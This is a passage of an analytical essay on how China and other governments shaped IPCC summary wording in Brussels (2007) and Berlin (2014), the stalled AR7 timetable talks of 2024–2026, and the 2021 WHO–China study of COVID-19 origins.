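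The authors explained that they had several independent lines of evidence. Each deserved high confidence alone, and because they all agreed, the overall conclusion deserved more. In a simplified calculation, a reader starts with even odds, and one line of evidence raises the chance that the finding is right to 8 in 10, or odds of 4 to 1. A second line of equal strength multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent, which already counts as very high confidence.

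The calculation works only if the lines of evidence are independent. If studies of glaciers and studies of earlier springs rely on the same temperature records, or if journals seldom publish studies that find no change, the second line of evidence adds less. Such an objection would have been a fair scientific challenge. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records China's claim that scientists in its delegation disagreed with the authors, but it records no argument from those scientists.

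A contact group led by Belgium and Sudan failed to settle the matter, which returned to the plenary early on Friday, the last day. The authors asked for a footnote recording their disagreement if the plenary removed "very". They also asked to record a formal protest, because they thought it unprecedented for a government to cast doubt on their work by questioning sound and widely used methods. The American delegation then suggested deleting the confidence level and leaving the rest. Japan wanted a footnote giving the authors' view, which the authors strongly supported, but the plenary didn't add one.

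| Version | Where the effects were visible | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' draft | All continents and some oceans | Very high |
| Chinese and Saudi proposal | Not in dispute | High |
| British proposal | Not in dispute | "Very likely" |
| Authors' fallback | Not in dispute | Lower, with a footnote recording that they disagreed |
| Approved text | All continents and most oceans | None |

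The approved sentence covers more of the world than the first draft did, but this change was not part of the American compromise. In a press report reposted by van Houcke (2007), Joel Smith, one of the drafting authors, gave a version that he and his co-authors had wanted. That version already cited observations from "most oceans" and still carried very high confidence.

Cynthia Rosenzweig, a NASA scientist, delivered the authors' protest. Black (2007), in *Stark picture of a warming world*, a BBC report from Brussels, writes that she then left the room, but according to the Associated Press account, which Fox News published as *Scientists*, she left the building and later came back. The Associated Press watched the last three and a half hours of the meeting, which few outsiders do, but it also relied on interviews, so its reporter may not have seen her go. Black also names Russia among the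 governments that disliked the sentence, whereas the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentions only China and Saudi Arabia.

Accounts of the authors' mood also conflict. A Greenpeace observer told the Associated Press that "they were all mad", while Rosenzweig told Black that she was very happy with the final sentence. Both could be true, since the authors lost on many other points that night.

The deletion probably did little harm to this sentence. Most ministers would read it as a plain statement of fact, which may sound stronger than a claim with a confidence level. But they could no longer tell that the authors were surer of it than of nearby findings marked only "high confidence".

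### What else governments changed that week

Some of China's other objections in Brussels made the summary more accurate. The draft implied that crop yields would fall everywhere if temperatures rose by more than 3°C. China disputed this, the authors checked, and the text now limits the fall to "some regions". China also asked why a heading on marine and freshwater life was given very high confidence when two of its three examples had only high confidence. Australia argued for caution, and the plenary lowered the level. A heading can deserve more confidence than its examples under the authors' reasoning about independent evidence, so this change is more debatable than the one on crops.

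Other Chinese objections failed. China suggested removing the whole statement on ocean acidification, but Norway opposed this. The agreed text was more definite than the draft and added that the oceans have become more acidic since 1750. China also wanted another passage to mention emissions since 1750, presumably because early industrialisation was mostly Western, but the plenary chose different wording.

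In at least one case, the United States removed more text than China did. With Saudi support, it removed an entire section listing the regions and systems most at risk, although Germany, France, Canada, Sudan, Japan and several others wanted to keep it. The American delegate did not object to the substance but thought the section repeated others and that there was no time to discuss it. France complained that one or two delegations could remove text in this way. The United States also opposed a sentence about severe local economic damage in North America, and the sentence was dropped.

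India objected to wording that described Himalayan glaciers as disappearing and asked for "recede" instead. Its motives may have been political, but the change saved the IPCC from a worse embarrassment. The full report contained a claim that these glaciers could vanish by 2035, a bad error that had passed expert review and that the IPCC had to disown in 2010. American delegates in Brussels had noticed that the date looked inconsistent, and governments kept the claim out of the summary.

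Chris Field, an author of the North America chapter, thought that American officials mainly wanted the evidence to support each point, which he considered appropriate even when it meant losing a strong statement. He called the Chinese and Saudi attempts to change the authors' judgements of likelihood "inappropriate and unjustified". His comments appear in *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming* (2007), a comparison of the leaked draft with the approved text by the campaign site DeSmogBlog. His view of the headline dispute is persuasive, but the contrast between careful Americans and obstructive Chinese was less clear during the rest of the week.

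Comparisons of the draft with the approved summary can also exaggerate the damage. The Associated Press reported that "hundreds of millions" of potential flood victims had become "many millions". But the draft figure referred to people vulnerable to flooding, while the final figure refers to the additional people floods would affect each year by the 2080s, which should be a smaller number. The Associated Press also found that the draft's figure of up to 120 million people at risk of hunger was missing from the approved summary, which is a better example of the damage.

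Lack of time made deletion easier. The session closed 19 hours late, and the interpreters had gone home at two in the morning. Martin Parry, the British co-chair, acknowledged that some parts were cut because there was no time to work through them. Delegates began the section on responses to climate change only at ten o'clock on the last night. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia then called for the removal of a paragraph on the amount of mitigation that would avoid particular impacts, and it was deleted.

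### Country groups in Berlin

In April 2014 delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the AR5 summary on mitigation. Its draft divided countries into the World Bank's four income groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle, which included China, and high. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that the charts showed emissions levelling off in rich countries and growing quickly in the upper-middle group. Business Insider's *We're Probably Doomed On Climate Because Developed Countries Can't Stop Sniping* reports that leaked drafts attributed the global increase in emissions mainly to growing populations and economies in China and other large developing countries.

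A contact group discussed the charts for three days. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) reports that IPCC authors argued that income predicted a country's emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. They added that researchers already used it widely, and that four groups worked best statistically because countries within each group were similar and the groups differed clearly.

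The opponents preferred the older division between developed and developing countries, or a division by region. Some argued that income left out history and national circumstances, and that World Bank categories should not be used in climate policy. They also made the technical objection that sorting countries by their income at a single date biases the results.

The objection has some force. Suppose two poor countries each emit 100 tonnes in 1990. By 2010 one has become middle-income and emits 300 tonnes, while the other is still poor and emits 110. A chart that groups them by their 2010 income shows middle-income emissions tripling and low-income emissions barely changing. A chart that groups them by their 1990 income shows a single poor group whose emissions roughly doubled, from 200 to 410 tonnes. The numbers in both charts are correct, but the first makes rapid emissions growth look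 like a trait of middle-income countries, when the country is in that group because its income rose.

The authors rightly objected that the main alternative, a single category for all developing countries, would hide the still-low emissions of the poorest ones by combining them with much larger emitters. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods and to use four largely unchanged groups. Several countries refused. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, told the plenary on Friday evening that there was no agreement, and the group met again to delete the charts.

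Four figures were deleted, along with the related paragraphs and the references to the underlying material in the full report. One of the figures grouped countries by region, although opponents of grouping them by income had suggested regions as an alternative. The analysis stayed in the chapters and the Technical Summary, a longer summary that governments don't approve line by line.

### China's part in the deletion

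Much of the press blamed Saudi Arabia, as in Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*. Since the published record doesn't name speakers in contact groups, the closest thing to a list of opponents is in the IPCC's official record of the session, IPCC (2014), which names 13 governments that expressed reservations about the income groups:

- Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Qatar, Egypt, Jordan, Sudan and Syria
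- India, Malaysia and the Maldives
- Venezuela, Bolivia and the Bahamas

China is not among the 13 governments that had reservations. The reservations concerned the working group's report as well as its summary, so these governments went further than supporting a deletion. Not all of them had large or growing emissions to defend. The Bahamas, a small island state threatened by hurricanes and rising seas, was in the same group as the United States because the World Bank classifies both as high-income countries.

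China may have argued for the deletion in private and then had no reason to complain in public once the charts were gone. It would also have benefited without saying anything. The delegation probably disliked the charts, since China had an interest in their removal and had complained in writing about the focus on 2000 to 2010, saying that results for that period were highly sensitive to the choice of years. This evidence does not establish that China led the opposition.

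Chinese scientists had helped to produce the draft. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2014) lists Zhou Dadi and Zou Ji among its drafting authors, although this doesn't mean that they favoured dividing countries by income. A government that nominates an author can still object to the result. Beijing needed the later stages to challenge the draft, which is some evidence that it did not control the text through the Chinese authors.

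### Why a chart can matter in treaty talks

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set numerical emissions limits only for developed countries, which are listed in Annex I of the 1992 climate treaty. China is not on the list. By 2014 governments were negotiating the protocol's replacement, which became the Paris Agreement, and the old division was open to change. *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*, by Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), who helped write the mitigation report, called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" in those negotiations.

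A delegate who wanted new obligations for China could have used the income charts to argue that the fastest-growing source of emissions lay outside Annex I. Developing countries feared that the charts would let rich countries reopen the question of who should bear the cost, according to newspaper reports summarised by Dialogue Earth. Counting from 1750 or dividing emissions by population would have supported the Chinese position. One reviewer, whose comment Hughes identifies with the position of developed-country governments, wanted the discussion of historical responsibility to stop distinguishing between developed and developing countries. The reviewer pointed out that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions from 1850 to 2010.

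China had already seen an IPCC table used in climate negotiations. The range of emission cuts in AR4 that Ding Zhongli and his colleagues attacked in 2009 came from a table later known as the Bali Box. Negotiators took the table into the 2007 climate conference in Bali as a possible way to divide cuts between developed and developing countries. They eventually rejected the approach, but it shaped the discussion. In Berlin, the authors promised that the income groups had no meaning outside the report. After Bali, governments had reason to doubt that the authors could keep that promise.

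David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who also worked on the report, published the deleted material in *Science* in July 2014. They argued that emissions from industrialising countries had grown so much that no future agreement could work without those countries. This was reasonable, and the Paris Agreement did ask every country to make a pledge. But it is a conclusion about what governments should do, which shows why opponents did not see the chart as a neutral description. Dubash and colleagues, writing in the same issue, thought the IPCC should address the political implications of how it presents data instead of trying to separate them from the science.

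### Evidence, framing and responsibility

The four Chinese interventions below, two from each meeting, include challenges to whether a finding was true, to the emphasis given to a finding China accepted, and to what an accepted finding implied about who should act.

| Authors' draft | China's objection | What it was about | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of 29,000 sets of observations fit a warming trend (Brussels) | Questioned the figure | Evidence | "More than 89%" |
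| Adaptation alone will not be enough, and mitigation is needed (Brussels) | Wanted the paragraph deleted, as did Saudi Arabia | Who should act, and how | Paragraph kept, mitigation sentence cut |
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in the three previous decades (Berlin) | Questioned its accuracy, as did Canada | Mostly emphasis | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger increases in later decades |
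| More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years (Berlin) | Thought land-use emissions too uncertain for "high confidence" | Evidence and responsibility | "About half", still with high confidence but without the totals |

The first change is harmless and slightly more precise. The second removes a finding without any evidence against it. The third had little effect, because the plenary also approved a sentence a few lines later with the information the drafters had wanted to put first. That sentence gives annual growth of 2.2 per cent from 2000 to 2010, compared with 1.3 per cent from 1970 to 2000.

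The last one is harder to judge. Estimates of emissions from forests and farmland are uncertain, and 1,100 out of 2,000 is 55 per cent, which "about half" describes fairly well. But recent emissions matter to China because they include most of its own. China also wanted to add regional figures for historical emissions per person, which would depend on many of the same uncertain estimates. If China had been concerned only with evidence, it would presumably have applied the same standard to both.

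### What other delegations do

Arguments over IPCC wording began before China took much part in them. In 1990, when governments discussed the first assessment, the United States wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted to mention possible benefits for farming, and Brazil brought its own study of deforestation. By four in the morning, delegates were shouting at one another on the podium. Written accounts of the 1990 and 1995 meetings contain few Chinese interventions.

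The most notorious obstruction was in Madrid in 1995, over the physical science summary of the second assessment. According to participants, the Saudi delegation exchanged notes with an industry lobbyist, stayed away from the small group where authors and delegates worked out the wording, and then objected in the plenary to what the group had agreed. The delegation dropped its objection only when threatened with a footnote naming it alone.

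A similar dispute arose in 2018 over the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia objected to a passage on how far national pledges fell short of that limit, but dropped the objection when the meeting was about to record it in a footnote.

The threat of a footnote works on a delegation that objects alone. In Brussels, Saudi Arabia objected alongside China, and Japan's proposed footnote would have given the authors' opinion without naming either country. In Berlin, 13 governments asked to have their reservations recorded, so they were evidently not worried about being named. This fits Johnston's idea of social influence. Chinese diplomats who dislike being isolated will find it easier to hold out if another government makes the same objection.

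Saudi Arabia has since made a different kind of objection. During the approval of the AR6 mitigation summary in 2022, it asked seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. The word limits a statement to uncaptured emissions, which leaves room to keep burning fossil fuels. In March 2023, the meeting on the AR6 synthesis summary overran by two days while officials from China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the European Union, among others, argued over wording.

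China's tactics are therefore fairly ordinary, but its position is unusual. The treaty system treats it as a developing country although it is the world's largest emitter, so it has more to lose than almost any other country when authors change how countries are categorized. It also has many scientists who can supply technical objections. The Brussels delegation used its own scientists' disagreement as an argument, which a government with one delegate and no climate researchers could hardly do. This expertise made China better informed and its objections harder to dismiss.

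### Whether approval weakens findings or commits governments to them

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, thought governments in Berlin had objected to any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions. National Geographic (2014) reported that nearly three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject was removed. His complaint was not limited to China and Saudi Arabia, since rich countries also objected to some passages. Victor criticized the process for letting a few countries block findings that many scientists have agreed on after years of review.

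After the night in Brussels, Parry gave the usual defence of government approval, telling Black that the secret of the process was that "governments buy in" and that the summary would otherwise be "just another report". Yvo de Boer, then the UN's top climate official, called the compromise a difficult choice. Some countries would not have accepted the science in the document if the original wording had stayed, he said, but with the change "the countries are bound to this". Dubash and colleagues also wanted to keep government approval, because it gives governments a sense of ownership that an ordinary technical report would not.

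Approving an IPCC summary makes it awkward, at most, for a government to deny a finding later. China, for example, can't easily claim that warming has had no effect on natural systems, since its delegation agreed in Brussels to a sentence saying that it has. But the summaries impose no legal duties, and governments sometimes distance themselves from text their own delegates approved. In December 2018, two months after the approval of the 1.5°C summary, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

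Governments can also act on findings they have never approved. Researchers did not need any government's consent to trace CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Beijing disputed their estimate but still raided the factories. The comparison is imperfect, because closing a few illegal plants is much cheaper than restructuring an energy system, and China already had a legal duty to close them. But it suggests that agreement on wording matters less than what a government stands to lose by acting.

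The critics' case also has weaknesses. They usually compare the approved summary with the authors' draft, but the full report is a better standard, and the summaries do fairly well against it. Field considered the Brussels text "true to the underlying science", even after criticizing China, and Edenhofer thought the Berlin summary was still scientifically credible. Both men had worked on these reports and had some reason to defend them, but the record of the meetings broadly supports them. Governments removed or blurred findings far more often than they inserted false ones.

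Authors can also refuse to cooperate. Grist, an environmental magazine, called this their own veto, because no government wants scientists to walk out and accuse it of suppressing evidence. In Brussels the protest probably kept "high confidence" from appearing under the authors' names, but it couldn't restore "very high". In Berlin the authors couldn't prevent the charts' removal, so they published them in a journal. Hughes considers such gestures largely symbolic, since they reach other scientists more than governments.

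The strongest criticism of the process is that an objector can get text deleted by holding out, without persuading anyone. Victor doubted that any body that needs consensus could handle such topics and thought people should rely more on national assessments. In a dispute about China's emissions, this would mean competing reports from Beijing and Washington, and each side could ignore the other's. Dubash and colleagues suggested that scientists and governments talk more, and earlier, which might have exposed the problem with income groups before the authors built four charts around them.

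The IPCC could also keep government approval of its summaries but make deletion harder. If the Brussels meeting had used the existing rule on recording differing views, as Japan and the authors wanted, the Chinese and Saudi delegations could have withheld their support for "very high confidence", and ministers would still have known what the authors thought. But recording dissent in a footnote deters only governments that mind being seen to disagree, and the 13 governments in Berlin did not. Using the rule there would have kept the charts in the summary, but those governments might then have refused to accept the summary as a basis for negotiation.

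## The IPCC timetable dispute of 2024 to 2026

Governments have argued since January 2024 about when the three working groups should deliver their parts of AR7, and they still have no schedule. China wants more time than the IPCC's scientific leaders have proposed, but it has mostly let India and Saudi Arabia argue for it. China stated its own preference most clearly in Lima in October 2025.

### Why 2028 matters

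Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. The first drew on AR6 and ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels. The second is due to end at a UN climate conference in November 2028, and governments are supposed to use it when they set their next emissions targets. A report approved in 2029 would be too late for the second stocktake and about four years old by the third, in 2033.

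Even a report released in autumn 2028 would come too late for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028 according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). That account was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries. Ministers could still cite a September report in November.

The underlying problem is that an IPCC cycle takes about seven years, while stocktakes happen every five. In 2017 the Panel considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake, but a task group couldn't choose between these options.

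### From Istanbul to Hangzhou

In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed to finish the AR7 synthesis report by late 2029 but did not agree on when the working groups should report. They failed to settle this in Sofia that summer. There is little public evidence of what China said at these two sessions. The Taipei Times (2025) listed China with Saudi Arabia, Russia and India among the countries that had pushed back against a 2028 schedule.

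The IPCC made its third attempt to agree on a timetable in Hangzhou, China, from 24 February to 1 March 2025. The co-chairs of the working groups proposed finishing the reports on physical science, impacts and mitigation in May, June and July 2028. India, supported by Saudi Arabia and South Africa, wanted July 2028, December 2028 and April 2029. Italy and Ireland offered an extra month or two, which India and South Africa thought too little. The meeting overran by more than 30 hours, so most of the smallest delegations had left before it ended. The remaining delegations agreed on the outlines of the reports, allowed the search for authors to begin and postponed the decision on the schedule.

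Accounts of China's role in Hangzhou differ. Keating, McSweeney and Tandon (2025) wrote in *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* that the Chinese hosts were among those pushing for a longer deadline. Climate Home News, which spoke to three delegates, reported that China, Saudi Arabia and India "strongly pushed back" against the 2028 plan. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) names India, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and South Africa as the countries that asked the plenary for a new schedule. It records only a question from China, about how the IPCC would align with future stocktakes given their five-year cycle.

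These accounts are compatible. Delegates spent much of the last day in a huddle, a small informal negotiation, and the Bulletin doesn't report who argued for what there. China's question also favoured the objectors, since the answer is that the IPCC has no plan for 2033. The press was probably right about what China wanted, but there is much less evidence that China led the opposition.

China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, gave one of the opening speeches that week. He urged the IPCC to support "common but differentiated responsibilities", the climate treaty's principle that every country must act but rich countries must do more. He also wanted the IPCC to look at climate finance, which he considered far too low. Asking the Panel to support the principle was odd, especially in a speech that also appealed to the spirit of science, because IPCC reports are supposed to be neutral about policy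 and governments have disputed the principle's meaning for decades.

Zhang Xiaoye, the Chinese co-chair of Working Group I, presented the outline of the physical science report. Another Chinese participant, Xueting Peng, and María José Sanz of Spain led a contact group on a report about how countries should count the carbon dioxide they remove from the air. The group agreed on most of the outline but not on whether to cover removal from the sea and other waters, which Saudi Arabia wanted and several European governments opposed.

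China did not side with India and Saudi Arabia on every issue. It supported a proposal for plain-language overviews of the physical science chapters. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Algeria opposed the proposal until its supporters gave it up.

### A clearer Chinese position in Lima

When governments met again in Lima in October 2025, the Chinese delegation said authors needed more time to make a meaningful contribution, and that coordinating its government's reviews was difficult. The second complaint is believable, given how many people take part in those reviews.

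On the Tuesday evening, Zhang and a Dutch co-chair, Bart van den Hurk, presented a compromise. It gave reviewers more time and left two months between approval sessions, which moved the impacts report to July 2028 and the mitigation report to September. The next day the Chinese delegation called the plan unsatisfactory and said the cycle should continue to the second half of 2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025).

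Zhang had helped present a schedule that his government then rejected. This is some evidence that a Chinese co-chair doesn't simply act for Beijing, though he was presenting a joint proposal and may have had private doubts about it. The Chinese statement left open when the working group reports should appear. Governments had already agreed to a synthesis report by late 2029, and a cycle ending then could still include working group reports in 2028. Since China had just rejected a plan to produce them by 2028, it presumably wanted at least one of them later.

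The Panel let authors continue for another year without a full schedule. Skea, the IPCC chair, had called moving forward year by year the "worst option".

### Procedure in Bangkok

Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the Bangkok meeting in March 2026 because he saw no sign that governments would compromise. China and eight other countries objected, and the Panel put it back. A country that only wanted to delay would have had little reason to object. But Saudi Arabia, one of the nine, also warned that the Panel might be unable to approve its next budget without a timetable, so some of the nine may have expected the coming budget to help them get a later date.

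The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records that China backed two proposals. One was Singapore's suggestion that governments send in their views and the secretariat turn them into a paper of options, which Canada, Nepal, South Korea and Mexico also supported. The other was a task group open to all governments, which India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya and Brazil also favoured. Many European, Latin American and Pacific delegations opposed the task group, and several wanted the discussion to start from the co-chairs' schedule.

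The Chinese delegation argued that informing the stocktake was not the IPCC's only important purpose, and that both the co-chairs and the Panel had a part in setting the timetable. India went further and insisted that the Panel had final authority. The session ended without a decision.

### Four schedules and an unpaid year

In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven possible schedules to four, which Bomzan lists. The last column is calculated from the dates.

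| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports finished before the November 2028 conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Three |

Option 1 was the Lima compromise. Skea's paper for the meeting based option 3 on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, although India thought it unfair to label options with the names of governments. The gap between the two sides' dates for the mitigation report had grown from nine months to ten since Hangzhou.

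All four options put the physical science report, which Zhang co-chairs, within a month of the same date. The dispute was about impacts and mitigation, the subjects of the two summaries that caused the trouble in Brussels and Berlin. No option would deliver more than one report before the technical phase ends in June.

Keating, writing for Carbon Brief in October, names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as among the loudest supporters of publishing the impacts and mitigation reports after the stocktake. China is not on that list, but it had not changed sides. In November, EconoTimes' *EU Presses for IPCC Reports Before 2028 Global Stocktake* (2026), relaying AFP, counted it among the countries that wanted a 2029 timetable. In December, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) again listed it among the objectors.

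The budget had by now become part of the dispute, because the Panel approves spending one year at a time and the cost of 2027 depends on which meetings take place that year. Skea suspended the session on 16 October with neither the timetable nor the budget settled, which left the IPCC without an approved budget beyond the end of December. As in Hangzhou, many delegations from the poorest countries and small islands had already left when the meeting ran over (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, Reuters).

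Governments resumed the session online, agreed a 2027 budget early on 4 December, and put off the timetable until their meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that work could continue on every planned report. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, Zhang's fellow co-chair, called this announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

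In April Skea had said that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted delay have largely got it. As in Berlin, they only had to withhold agreement, because each failed meeting makes the earlier dates harder to keep.

### Whether more time would help developing countries

The case for more time is mainly about who can take part. Indian delegates argue that scientists in developing countries need longer to publish research that the IPCC can assess, and that without the extra time the reports will rely even more on work from rich countries. A ministry with a handful of climate specialists may also have to review long drafts back to back while preparing for the annual UN conference. Kenya called a realistic timetable "a great equalizer" and worried most about the impacts report, which has the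 most chapters.

India adds that no IPCC rule requires reports to meet a stocktake deadline. It also pointed out in Bangkok that even if AR7 were ready in 2027, the next cycle's reports could not be ready for the 2033 stocktake. This is a good argument for redesigning the cycle, but a weaker one for missing the one stocktake that the reports could still be ready for.

Supporters of the 2028 date reply that the proposed schedule is no more rushed than earlier ones. Antigua and Barbuda calculated that the cycle would last about six and a half years, in line with AR5 and AR6. A longer cycle also creates more work, because authors have to assess the research published in the meantime. Joy Pereira, the Malaysian co-chair of Working Group III, warned that the volunteer authors might lose interest.

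Developing countries disagree about delaying the reports, which is the greatest weakness in the case for delay. Small island states and many of the least developed countries want the reports in 2028, as do Chile, Colombia and Nepal. Governments with few climate scientists of their own depend most on the IPCC when they negotiate. Their delegates are also the ones who have to leave when meetings overrun. As a result, many poor countries have repeatedly been absent at the end of debates about including them.

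China's difficulty with reviews may be real, but it has more researchers and officials to share the work than almost any other country. It also has an interest in a late mitigation report, because as the largest emitter it would face more pressure in 2028 if governments had just approved new findings on how quickly emissions need to fall. No public evidence shows that this is Beijing's reason. Skea said after Hangzhou that the opposition was about the burden of reviews and not about the stocktake, but that is hard to reconcile with Russia's complaint in Lima that aligning the IPCC's work with the UN climate talks would send a negative signal. China also rejected the Lima compromise, which lengthened the reviews and kept the reports in 2028. This does not show which motive it had, because the reviews of two reports would still have overlapped, and a government worried only about workload could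 have rejected the plan too.

### The American absence and China's response

The Trump administration barred its officials from attending the Hangzhou session, the first IPCC session the United States had ever missed. NASA also ended the contract for the staff who support Working Group III, and the group's American co-chair, Kate Calvin, did not attend. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations. Individual Americans have remained involved. Calvin presented her group's progress in Lima and Bangkok, and another American, Ko Barrett, was the IPCC's interim secretary by October 2026.

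The deadlock began a year before the American absence, so the absence didn't cause it. The absence has done more harm to the IPCC's finances. Keating and her Carbon Brief colleagues calculated that the United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions since 1988, or more than 53 million Swiss francs. That averages roughly 1.4 million a year. The IPCC's shortfall for 2025 was 1.7 million, which a large government could easily cover.

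At the IPCC's session in Bangkok, the secretariat warned that the panel's fund would be empty by the end of 2028 if nothing changed. South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150 per cent, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records no Chinese pledge in that discussion. China does help in kind, for example by hosting the Hangzhou session. In Lima it was one of ten countries that complained when the secretariat left such help off its list of contributions.

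China hasn't gained leadership posts from the American withdrawal either. Governments elected Zhang in 2023, when the United States still took part, and Calvin kept her position. Peng's contact group in Hangzhou mediated on carbon removal, where China was not one of the main opponents. A Brazilian diplomat, Pedro Ivo Ferraz da Silva, led the contact groups on the timetable in Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa with colleagues from Denmark, Canada and Ireland. China would have struggled to lead them because it had already taken a side.

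## The COVID-19 origins studies and the review of Fukushima water releases

Two other assessments dealt with questions that mattered far more to Beijing than a late climate report. The World Health Organization (WHO) studied how the COVID-19 pandemic began, including whether it could have started with an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed Japan's plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant into the Pacific. Chinese experts served on both assessments, but China held most of the evidence on the pandemic's origins, while Japan held most of the evidence on the water release.

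### The joint team in Wuhan

In May 2020 WHO's member governments asked the organisation to find the "zoonotic source" of the virus and its route into humans. This wording assumed that the source was an animal. China co-sponsored the request, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). In July WHO and China agreed on a first phase of short studies in Wuhan and a second phase of longer ones.

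The joint report on the first phase (WHO, 2021) describes a team of 17 Chinese and 17 international members. Ten of the international members were experts from ten countries, and the other seven came from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health. WHO chose the ten and sent the list to the Chinese government, which replied two weeks later that it had no objection. Liang Wannian led the Chinese half, and Peter Ben Embarek, a Danish food safety specialist at WHO, led the international half. All members served in a personal capacity and reached their conclusions jointly, so in practice neither half could publish a finding that the other rejected.

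The team had equal numbers of Chinese and international experts, but the Chinese experts had greater access to the data. Chinese researchers had carried out the first-phase studies before the international experts arrived in January 2021. The visitors reviewed the results and asked for further analyses, some of which they received. Their visit lasted 28 days, and they spent the first 14 in quarantine, working by video. They spent one week on site visits, including one to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

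The visitors relied on staff at 233 health institutions in Wuhan to search for early cases. The staff reviewed 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 and found 92 patients whose symptoms were compatible with COVID-19. Later tests and reviews ruled out all 92. From this and other data, the team concluded that the virus was unlikely to have been spreading substantially in those months. The result depends heavily on the initial screening. If the staff applied strict criteria, they could have missed mild cases, and only someone with the original records could repeat the search with looser ones.

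When the report came out in March 2021, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member governments that the international experts had had difficulty getting raw data. He also said that all hypotheses remained "on the table". The Chinese government disputes that it withheld information. Its chronicle of the study, in China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), lists what it arranged for WHO, including a video conference with the virologist Shi Zhengli and her team at the Wuhan institute.

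### Four hypotheses and one disputed phrase

The team ranked four ways the virus could have reached people. It gave its opinion of each on a five-point scale that it called arbitrary, from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". Unlike the IPCC's terms, these had no percentages attached. The last column gives the later view of SAGO, the advisory group WHO set up after the joint study.

| Route | Joint team's ranking, 2021 | Next steps the joint team proposed | SAGO's view, 2025 |
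|---|---|---|---|
| From a bat or similar host through another animal | Likely to very likely | Surveys of farms and market suppliers | An animal origin, with or without another host, has the best support |
| Directly from a bat or similar host | Possible to likely | Surveys of wild animals and people in contact with them | As above |
| On frozen food | Possible | Tests of leftover products, tracing of suppliers | No new evidence for it since 2022 |
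| Laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | No specific studies, only routine reviews of laboratories worldwide | Impossible to rule out or prove without more information |

The team treated the last two routes unevenly, ranking frozen food two steps above a laboratory incident. Yet it wrote that there was no conclusive evidence of infection through food, that the chance of the virus contaminating frozen goods from an animal host was very low, and that such an event would have been "extraordinary" in 2019. Chinese investigators did find live virus on imported packaging in Qingdao in 2020, which gave the frozen food hypothesis some support. But the virus had spread worldwide by then, so the finding is weak evidence of how the pandemic started. The hypothesis also suited Beijing because it allowed for a source abroad, as the market where many early patients had worked or shopped sold goods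 from 20 countries.

In favour of the laboratory route, the team noted that accidents happen, that the Wuhan institute had sequenced the closest known relative of the virus, and that another Wuhan laboratory had moved to a site near the market on 2 December 2019. Against this, there was no record of any laboratory holding a sufficiently similar virus before the outbreak. The team wrote that the three relevant laboratories in Wuhan were well run and had reported no suspicious illness among their staff and no antibodies to the virus in staff blood samples.

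In a documentary that Danish television broadcast in August 2021, Ben Embarek described how the team settled the wording. He said that it had been difficult to discuss the laboratory theory with his Chinese colleagues and that the two sides still disagreed 48 hours before the mission ended (Medical Xpress, 2021). His counterpart then accepted a discussion of the theory on condition that the report recommend no specific studies of it, according to Washington Post quotations relayed by TheBlaze, a partisan American site.

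China's ambassador in Copenhagen objected to the documentary. Feng (2021), in *Chinese ambassador in Denmark*, wrote that Ben Embarek had complained that journalists quoted him out of context. The South China Morning Post reported that WHO also denied its position had changed. But the joint report fits Ben Embarek's account of the bargain, because it proposes follow-up research on the first three routes and none on the fourth.

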